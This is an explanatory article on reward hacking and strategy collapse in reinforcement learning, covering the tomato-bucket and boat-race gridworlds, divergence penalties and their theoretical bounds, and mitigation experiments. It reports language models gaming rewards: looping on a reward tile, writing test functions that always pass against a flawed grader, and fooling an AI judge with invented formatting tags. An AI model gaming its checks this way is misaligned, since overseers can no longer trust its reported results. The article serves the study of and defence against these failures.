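# Behavioural diversity and divergence from reference policies as safeguards against reward hacking and strategy collapse

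## Rewards, reference policies and measures of behavioural difference

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. In each state of its surroundings, the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state and a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, training raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The actions may be motor commands for a robot or pieces of text for a language model. AI companies use reinforcement learning to shape the behaviour of models that first learned to predict text.

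Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they train the agent on an imperfect measure of it. This measure is called the proxy reward, and what the designers actually want is called the true reward. Training on a proxy can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. In reward hacking, the agent finds a way to earn proxy reward that does poorly on the true reward. In strategy collapse, the agent settles on one narrow way of earning reward even though others are as good.

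The usual safeguard against reward hacking penalises the agent for departing from a policy that people already trust. A rival proposal rewards the agent for behaving differently from some other policy, from its own earlier behaviour, or from other agents. Both approaches need a reference policy, which is a fixed policy to compare the learner with. The reference may be a trusted policy, like a model of ordinary human driving, or even one known to cheat. It may also be just the point where training starts, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, in which case it is called the base policy. Both approaches also need a measure of how far apart the two policies are, and the many available measures give very different results.

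### The tomato gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In one of them, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles, and at every step each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. At each step the agent receives a proxy reward equal to the number of plants that look watered. The true reward, which the agent never observes, is the number of plants that are actually watered. One tile holds a bucket. When the agent steps onto it, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, though the plants themselves haven't changed. The agent can therefore earn the highest possible proxy reward by standing there for the rest of the 100 steps.

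Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time in this world, and both learned to manipulate their observations instead of watering. They also raised the obvious objection that the test is unfair, because as far as the agent can tell, the bucket tile could be an ingenious device like a sprinkler that waters the whole garden at once. The agent cannot learn from the reward alone that the tile is a cheat, so steering it away requires information from another source, such as a reference policy.

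The garden has long been used as a test. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned it into text and gave it to language models with no task-specific training and no description of the goal. Over episodes of 50 steps, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 13.26 points of visible reward and 3.41 of true reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it earned nothing from the bucket. Its true reward was the highest of the four models they tried, but well below the best possible score of around 15.

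### What counts as reward hacking

"The agent scores well and does badly" is too loose to define reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point to two difficulties. First, a definition must separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. Training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but hardly anyone would call this hacking, because that reward was never a sensible proxy. Second, a definition needs a threshold for how badly the agent must perform, because training on a decent proxy can produce a merely mediocre agent, which isn't hacking either.

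Their solution takes both from the base policy. Let the base policy run, and record the true and the proxy reward for every state and action along the way. If the two are positively correlated over that record, the proxy is a reasonable one. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends with less true reward than the base policy had. In symbols, with J(π, R) for the average reward that policy π earns under reward function R (later steps count for somewhat less), hacking means

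J(π, true) < J(base, true).

The proxy itself is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it falls below this line.

A traffic simulator illustrates the definition. A few computer-controlled cars share a road with simulated human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward is low when commutes are long, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated as long as every car drives roughly as a person would. But if average speed is optimised hard enough, a controlled car stops on the on-ramp for good. The cars behind it can't merge, so highway traffic flows freely and the average speed rises. In the runs that Laidlaw and colleagues report, true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. They found the same pattern in their version of the tomato garden, where a sprinkler tile at the end of a narrow corridor replaces the bucket. The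 base policy, a competent gardener that moves at random a tenth of the time, earned a true reward of 5.86, while an agent trained on the proxy alone earned 2.35.

In both cases the problem arises in states that the base policy rarely visits. Human drivers do not park on on-ramps indefinitely, so the correlation does not show how good a proxy average speed is when one does. The definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in such states. It also covers rewards learned from human ratings. If the squared error of a learned reward, averaged over the base policy's behaviour, is at most a tenth of the variance of the true reward, then the correlation is at least 0.9, but the learned reward can still be badly wrong in states the base policy rarely visits.

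An older definition, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is much stricter. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward does the opposite. Almost every pair of rewards is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. They concede that the definition is conservative,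 and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls the later definition less strict.

A base policy that tosses a coin for each room cleans 1.5 rooms on average, and under it the attic-only proxy correlates with the true reward at about 0.58. A robot that cleans just the attic has a perfect proxy score but a true reward of 1, so true reward has fallen and the proxy is hackable. If the base policy instead cleans each room with probability one quarter, the correlation is still about 0.58, but the average is only 0.75 rooms, so the attic-only robot is an improvement. Under the older definition, the proxy is hackable in both cases. Under the newer one, the answer depends on a threshold, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explicitly sets at the reference policy's own true reward. This is convenient, but it is also a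 weakness, because almost nothing counts as hacking if the reference policy is bad enough.

### Strategy collapse, with and without hacking

Strategy collapse occurs when a policy, or a whole population of policies, concentrates on one or a few behaviours even though others do equally well under the reward used in training.

Strategies can collapse even when the reward has no flaw. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, use a small navigation world with several landmarks, in which the agent earns 1 for reaching any of them and 0 otherwise. Even if this is exactly what the designer wants, an agent that always heads for the same landmark and one that varies its destination both score perfectly, so the reward gives no reason to keep the variety. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)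 observes that classical reinforcement learning typically looks for a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward itself.

The tomato garden is an example of reward hacking without strategy collapse. Watering the tomatoes cannot earn as much proxy reward as standing in the bucket, so an agent that stands in the bucket has not dropped any alternative with equal proxy reward. It has found the policy that maximises the proxy, which is a bad policy.

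The boat race, another of the 2017 gridworlds, shows both at once. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Leike and colleagues point out that stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile earns just as much as sailing laps. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao show, GPT-5-mini fell into such a two-cell loop after step 36 and stayed there, even though its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation. They also trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, and these ended in the same loop, with about 22 points of visible reward and a true reward near zero. A much larger Qwen model sailed proper laps without any such training, earning 24.07 points of visible reward and 48.42 of true reward. Training therefore settled on the loop even though laps earn about as much visible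 reward and far more true reward.

It is doubtful that the smaller models "hacked" in the strict sense. They scored near the floor before training, so a true reward near zero may well be a gain over their base policy. Most people would still call their behaviour hacking, and it plainly is in the looser sense of earning proxy reward in ways that fail the true reward.

### Putting a number on difference

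The simplest way to compare two policies is to measure how differently they act in a single state. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the base policy takes one of them with probability 0.001, while the new policy takes it with probability 0.5.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, multiplies the new policy's probability of each action by the logarithm of the ratio between new and base probability, and adds up the results:

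0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.11 − 0.35 ≈ 2.8.

The chi-squared divergence squares the new probability of each action, divides by the base probability, adds up and subtracts one:

0.5² / 0.001 + 0.5² / 0.999 − 1 ≈ 250 + 0.25 − 1 ≈ 249.

KL and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the policies agree, but they differ on actions that the base policy rarely takes. If the base policy took the first action only once in 100,000 times, KL would rise to about 5.1 and chi-squared to about 25,000. This is because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer chi-squared as a penalty, since hacks tend to involve actions that the base policy almost never takes.

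Neither KL nor chi-squared is a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of the policies matters. Swapping the two policies in the same example gives about 0.7 for KL and 1.0 for chi-squared. Both are infinite if the new policy ever does something to which the reference gives zero probability. This may suit a designer who wants to stay close to a trusted policy, since it rules out anything that policy never does, but it is riskier for a designer who rewards difference, because a single rare action can then bring an enormous bonus.

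The comparison so far covers actions within a state but not how often the agent reaches that state. The occupancy measure is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. The usual version discounts the future by giving a visit at step t a weight of γ^t, for some γ slightly below one, and multiplies by 1 − γ so that the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward, discounted in the same way, is the sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's share times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure over state-action pairs therefore earn the same average reward under any reward function, true or proxy, that depends only on state and action.

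The formulas for KL and chi-squared divergence apply to occupancy measures just as they do to action distributions. The policy network outputs action probabilities directly, but occupancy measures have to be estimated. To estimate the divergence between them, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell which of two policies a given state and action came from. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures at that state and action.

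Researchers who collect many different behaviours often compare them using a behaviour descriptor, a short list of features chosen in advance, instead of probabilities. For the tomato garden, the descriptor might hold the number of plants the agent watered and the number of different tiles it visited. A diligent gardener could score (12, 30) and an agent in the bucket (0, 6), and the difference between them is the ordinary distance between these points. The descriptor is easy to read and takes little computation, but the distance does not reflect any feature missing from the list. In games for several agents, researchers can also use cross-play, the score that agents get when they have trained separately and must work together.

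For text, a common choice is embedding distance. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at a right angle. The designer does not have to specify features by hand, but the embedding model's training determines what counts as similar, and it is hard to tell from the vectors why two answers are far apart.

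### Similar actions, different outcomes

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate one way these measures can fail, using a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates an established dosing controller. They compare it with a policy that has a similar distribution over doses but is somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. The difference looks harmless at any one moment, but the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two policies are therefore close in their actions but far apart in occupancy, which here means how much time the patient spends at each glucose level. Optimising the cost proxy without any restraint lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000.

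A construction from one of their proofs shows the same effect more simply. An agent nearly always starts in a good room, and at each step it may cross into a bad room, which it can never leave. The base policy crosses with probability 1% per step and the new policy with 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good room is only about 0.004, but with γ at 0.99, the discounted share of time spent there falls from a half to about a third. Moving γ closer to one and shrinking both crossing probabilities in proportion can make the gap between the actions arbitrarily small, while the shift in occupancy stays the same size.

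From this they show that no penalty in a broad family based on differences between action distributions, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee against reward hacking in general. However the penalty is scaled, there is some environment with a correlated proxy in which a policy does better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. Such penalties may still work in a given application. A chi-squared penalty on differences in occupancy does have a guarantee.

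Chatbots have so far been an exception. If a model receives one prompt, writes one reply and gets one reward, the prompt does not depend on the policy, so the action and occupancy versions of both divergences are equal. For KL, this holds even if each token (a word or part of a word) is treated as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial text. The equality generally fails when the model uses tools or talks over several turns, because the responses it gets then affect what it sees next. A language model acting as an agent is therefore in much the same position as the insulin controller.

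### Different actions, same outcome

The opposite error is to count a trivial difference as diversity. Fu and colleagues drew several shortest paths across a five-by-five grid, from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two zigzag close to the diagonal and look much alike, while another runs along the edge. A sensible measure should give a larger distance between the first zigzag and the edge path than between the two zigzags.

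| Measure | Zigzag and zigzag (look alike) | Zigzag and edge (look different) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Earth mover's distance between actions | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Straight-line distance between states | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

KL divergence is useless here because each path is deterministic, so a single disagreement makes it infinite. The earth mover's distance, the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other, gets the order backwards when applied to actions. Only the measures that use the distance between visited cells match how different the paths look. Measuring only the overlap in visited cells is not enough. In a second comparison, the edge path shares no cell with either of two others, so an overlap measure rates both as equally different from it, although one of them also stays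 near the upper edge. Fu and colleagues propose building the distance between states into the measure, but then somebody has to choose that distance. They assume access to features that describe the objects in the scene, and in a more complicated world picking those features is much of the work.

They also give an example from simulated football, where a player who idles in the backfield, far from the attack, can take any actions without changing the team's play. An action-based measure scores the variation in those actions as high diversity.

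The same problem arises in the tomato garden. The gridworld has no action for standing still, so an agent stays in place by walking into a wall. Suppose the bucket tile is in a corner. One agent reaches it and pushes against the left wall for the rest of the episode, while another arrives by a different route and pushes against the upper wall. Their lists of actions can differ at every one of the 100 steps. Their occupancy measures over state-action pairs barely overlap, but their occupancy measures over states alone are similar because both agents spend nearly all their time in the same cell. The descriptor of plants watered and tiles visited is about (0, 6) for both. The two agents use the same hack, yet a search that rewards variety in action lists would keep both, as evolutionary searches on this gridworld have done.

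This matters for diversity pressure, which is any term in the training objective that rewards variety within a policy, within a population or over time. One form, repulsion, rewards distance from a named reference policy or, equivalently, penalises similarity to it. Suppose a designer has caught the agent that pushes against the left wall and trains a new one to be unlike it. If the measure compares actions, pushing against the upper wall counts as different. If it compares plants watered and tiles visited, the new agent may water the plants, or it may wander around watering nothing, since (0, 40) is also far from (0, 6). If the designer had instead rewarded closeness to a good gardener on the same two features, the objective would have penalised both the bucket and the wandering. The effect of any such method therefore depends on which reference policy it uses and how it measures difference.

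## Keeping a policy close to a trusted reference

A penalty for departing from a reference policy is the usual safeguard against reward hacking, and is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. The reference is usually the base policy, which has only learned to imitate good example answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the reference policy is also fluent and tends to follow instructions, qualities the learned reward may not protect.

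### The penalised objective and its solution

The learner maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(learner, reference),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. For text, developers usually estimate the KL term token by token, as the log of the learner's probability for the token minus the log of the reference's.

If each complete answer counts as one behaviour x, exactly one policy maximises this objective:

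π(x) = reference(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of reference(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) over all behaviours, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because, for any learner, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the learner and this policy. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so every other policy scores lower.

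Suppose the reference shows the intended behaviour half the time, a useless one 49% of the time and a hack 1% of the time.

| Behaviour | Reference | Proxy reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 50% | 1 | 70.7% | 78.1% | 25.2% |
| Useless | 49% | 0 | 25.5% | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| Hack | 1% | 2 | 3.8% | 11.5% | 74.7% |

If the intended behaviour has a true value of 1 and all others have 0, the true reward equals the intended behaviour's share. As β falls, the true reward rises from 0.50 under the reference policy to a peak of 0.78 at β ≈ 0.51, then drops below 0.50 once β is under about 0.26. A well-chosen penalty beats both the reference and unrestrained training, but the proxy reward alone isn't enough to find one, because it keeps rising as β falls.

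If the reference produced the hack once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, the hack would still overtake the intended behaviour at β ≈ 0.08, compared with about 0.26. Making the hack 10,000 times rarer therefore allows a penalty only about three times weaker. Only behaviour that the reference never shows has zero probability whatever the value of β.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a similar model to show why such errors are hard to spot in advance. Suppose one in a thousand of the base policy's outputs is bad, and the proxy rates bad outputs one point above good ones when they are really one point worse. The proxy's squared error, averaged over the base policy's outputs, is only 0.004, so the proxy looks very accurate. Yet bad outputs make up more than half of the trained policy's answers once β is below about 0.14. An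 expert who checked a thousand of the base policy's outputs would expect to find one bad one.

They have the expert label outputs that a policy might come to favour if it were optimised for the current proxy or a slightly different one. They tried this on clinical notes and on a test of sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. Correcting the proxy with labels on these outputs reduced the hacking, which persisted when the labels were on the base policy's outputs instead.

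### A lower bound on true reward

The case for the penalty rests on three premises. Designers choose a proxy that tracks the true reward over ordinary behaviour. Hacks consist of behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. And a penalty on divergence stops the learner from making rare behaviour common. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about proxies that have a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. For every policy that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits,

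true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the policy's average reward minus the base policy's. The two σ are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, so the formula measures gains in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0 for a perfect proxy and approaches 1 as the correlation r approaches 0.

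The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean zero and variance one under the base policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward, has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

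At a correlation of 0.9, √(1 − r²) is about 0.44 and 1/r is about 1.11. If a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward and χ² is 1, true reward has risen by at least 1.11 × (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.63 standard deviations. For the same proxy gain, the guaranteed rise is only 0.14 if χ² is 4, and the bound is −0.34 if χ² is 9, so the policy may be worse than the base. Even with a proxy this good, the bound is positive only when the proxy gain exceeds 0.44 × √χ². In the earlier example, where an action's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.5, χ² was about 249. If occupancy shifted by that much, the proxy would have to gain almost seven standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

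A designer should therefore maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). The base policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot earn less true reward than the base policy, but it may not earn more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on both proxy and true reward, yet no policy makes the bound positive. For every such r, they also construct environments in which maximising the bound gives the highest possible true reward.

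Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Writing g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, they obtain

true gain / σ_true ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

For r = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the sharper bound guarantees an improvement of 0.9 instead of 0.63. But both bounds become positive at the same point, so the sharper one doesn't certify improvement for any additional policies. Both also require a value for r, which nobody can compute without access to the true reward.

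### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the traffic, insulin and tomato problems and on two others. In one, the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated epidemic, and the proxy omits the political downsides of the policy's decisions. The other is RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one standing in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight, where higher is better.

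| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |
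| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, hacking also occurred in the two new environments. Penalising differences in action restored true reward to about the base policy's level or above, but gave no real improvement over that policy for insulin and the epidemic. The occupancy penalty did better wherever the two penalties' results differed. It closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward for insulin, but little of it for the epidemic.

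These figures make the method look better than it might in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who didn't have the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way. However, occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than action penalties, so a designer using them would depend less on a lucky guess.

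Liu and colleagues also found that, in some environments, policies trained with the original method still visited states that the reference never reaches, even though the penalty there should be enormous. They traced this to the network that estimates the divergence, which received too few updates to keep up with the policy. The visits fell sharply when the network was trained more thoroughly. They saw no such visits in the epidemic and insulin problems, but they caution that the network may have failed to detect them.

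In language models, the penalty can also reduce the benefit of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks as long as that function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4%, but 49.8% of the answers were hacks, meaning wrong solutions with a test that always passes. The hacking rate was higher, at 53.6%, when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking. A KL penalty eliminated the hacks but raised accuracy only to 40.7%, about a third of the gain without the penalty.

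The same experiment also tested a narrower penalty. The model trained under a prompt that cast it as a programmer, while the KL term compared it with the original model only under the default prompt. Hacking under the training prompt fell to 0.2%, and accuracy was 44.2%. The researchers hypothesise that discouraging the exploit under one prompt makes the model less likely to find it by chance under others. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so its ranking is uncertain, but the drop in hacking is far too large to be noise.

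### Faults in the reference

In the closed-form solution, two behaviours with equal proxy reward keep the same relative probability as in the reference policy, whatever β is. If the reference policy gives correct but rude answers three times as often as correct and polite ones, and the proxy checks only correctness, the ratio stays at three to one. In theory this also preserves harmless variety, although policies trained under a KL penalty can still become less varied.

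Hacks that the reference already commits are a more serious problem. If two numbers in the first table are swapped, so that the reference hacks 50% of the time and does the intended thing 1% of the time, the hack takes 88% of the probability at β = 1. A stronger penalty lowers this towards 50% but never below it, because the behaviour with the highest proxy reward is always at least as likely as it is under the reference. The formal guarantee still holds, but it only ensures a true reward no lower than that of a policy that hacks half the time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal base policy leads to a nearly optimal result, which shows how much the choice of reference matters. If the reference is known to hack, a designer may prefer to penalise similarity to it instead.

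### Rewards with heavy tails

The KL penalty can fail even with a good reference if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examine how quickly the probability of an error under the base policy falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

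They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This policy almost always copies the base policy, but very rarely produces an output whose proxy reward has an enormous error. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the policy must raise the average reward by about 10 points.

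- With t = 1,000, it needs such an output 1% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.15.
- With t = 1,000,000, once in 100,000 times is enough, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003.

The policy is then almost identical to the base policy and has almost the same true reward, but its proxy reward is 10 points higher. A gain of 1,000 points only requires a larger t. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the closed-form solution, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

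If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t) that the reward exceeds t, both versions of the recipe would require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward. In that case, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Measuring KL over occupancy instead of actions does not help, as they point out. But chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million in the example above as the outputs get rarer. This agrees with the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the rewards to have finite variance. The example meets that condition, but some distributions with heavier tails don't.

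Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for such tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and the one ambiguous case involved random tokens, which no sensible base policy would write. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, too little to justify a KL divergence of about 13.

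The theorem is therefore more a warning about future rewards than a diagnosis of those two models. It shows that bad policies with a high score exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find other policies, with high reward and high KL. Capping the reward rules out the phenomenon but not ordinary hacking, since the rewards in the first table never exceed 2 and the hack can still take over. Their positive result doesn't settle the matter for light tails either, since they suspect that errors in practice are not independent of the true reward.

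### When no penalty weight works

The size of the penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is for the reference, regardless of its quality. If the reference in the first table had produced an excellent solution 1% of the time, with a proxy reward of 2, training would have treated it the same way as the hack. A penalty can therefore separate improvements from hacks only if the improvements are closer to the reference or earn more proxy reward. GARDO, a method for image generators, is meant to reduce this problem by applying the penalty only to selected samples.

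Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained three policies in each of four gridworlds. The safe policy learned in a version of the world without the opportunity to hack, the hacking policy learned from the observed reward, and the intended policy learned from the true reward. For each gridworld, they then tested whether any penalty weight λ would rank the intended policy above both of the others when policies were scored by observed reward minus λ times their divergence from the safe policy.

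Two conditions must hold. Write J for a policy's observed reward and D for its divergence from the safe policy. To beat the safe policy, the intended one needs

λ < (J_intended − J_safe) / D_intended.

To beat the hack, assuming the hack lies further from the safe policy, it needs

λ > (J_hack − J_intended) / (D_hack − D_intended).

Suppose the safe policy earns 10 at a divergence of 0, the intended policy earns 14 at a divergence of 4, and the hack earns 30 at a divergence of 6. The penalty weight λ has to be below 1 for the intended policy to beat the safe one, and above 8 for it to beat the hack, which is impossible. If the hack were at a divergence of 30, any λ between about 0.62 and 1 would work.

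Besides the tomato garden, the worlds included Box Moving, where a tile gives five spurious points and the best way to collect them is to push a box in the wrong direction. In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut brings a visible punishment only when a supervisor is present. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable. The algorithm learns a value for each action, and Opryshko and colleagues turned these values into policies in two ways. The softmax policy picks higher-valued actions more often, and the other policy picks the highest-valued action but acts at random 5% of the time. The table shows the share of ten training runs in which some λ worked.

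| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato garden | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no weight worked in any run, and in the other seven, the working weight could differ from run to run. Chi-squared over occupancy, the version with the guarantee, had the same problem.

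The test requires more than avoiding the hack, though, since a large enough λ always ranks the safe policy above it. A real learner can also choose policies other than these three, including some that improve modestly on the safe one, so the result is compatible with the tomato experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the penalised agent clearly outscored its base policy. The test does show that a penalty strong enough to suppress a high-reward hack often rules out the best legitimate policy too.

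Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that uses no reference policy. When the agent meets a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both policies by the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. But instead of a trusted policy, the method needs initial data that can be trusted to be free of hacks, so that the agent can form its estimate. In the tomato garden, it also needed a model of the world that was unaffected by the bucket.

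### Resetting the reference and smoothing the gradient

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed it to let their models move further from the base, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The paper examines two alternatives to the penalty.

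The first keeps the penalty but resets its reference to the current policy at regular intervals. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β), so in theory i complete rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/i. Five rounds at β = 1 in the first table would end where β = 0.2 does, with a hack share of 75%.

In practice, resets did much better than that. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. With resets, the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, and two of the three other models also improved, by 8 and 16 points. The fourth fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. Lowering β alone did not reproduce the gain in the model they tried it on. They argue that resets helped because long training between them leads the policy to flat regions,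 where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model turned out to be more accurate.

The second alternative, gradient regularisation, aims for flat regions directly. It drops the KL term and penalises the squared length of the gradient, the vector training uses to update the network's weights. The reasoning is that if the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. The proof assumes continuous actions with bell-shaped noise, which does not describe text, so the case for language models rests on experiments. The figures below are percentage win rates for following instructions and percentage accuracy on school mathematics problems.

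| Task and source of reward | Model size (billions of parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
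| Mathematics, AI judge | 0.5 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 1.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The value of the KL penalty depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. When fixed rules set the reward, the penalty was useless or harmful. With an AI judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In such runs, the models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could encourage hacking if the proxy reward has a flat region where it is wrong.

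A later experiment suggests that this concern is justified, or at least that smoothing is not enough. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward with the loophole removed. All runs included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). After one pass through the data, true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training and 0.39 with gradient regularisation. After two passes, it was 0.00 for both.

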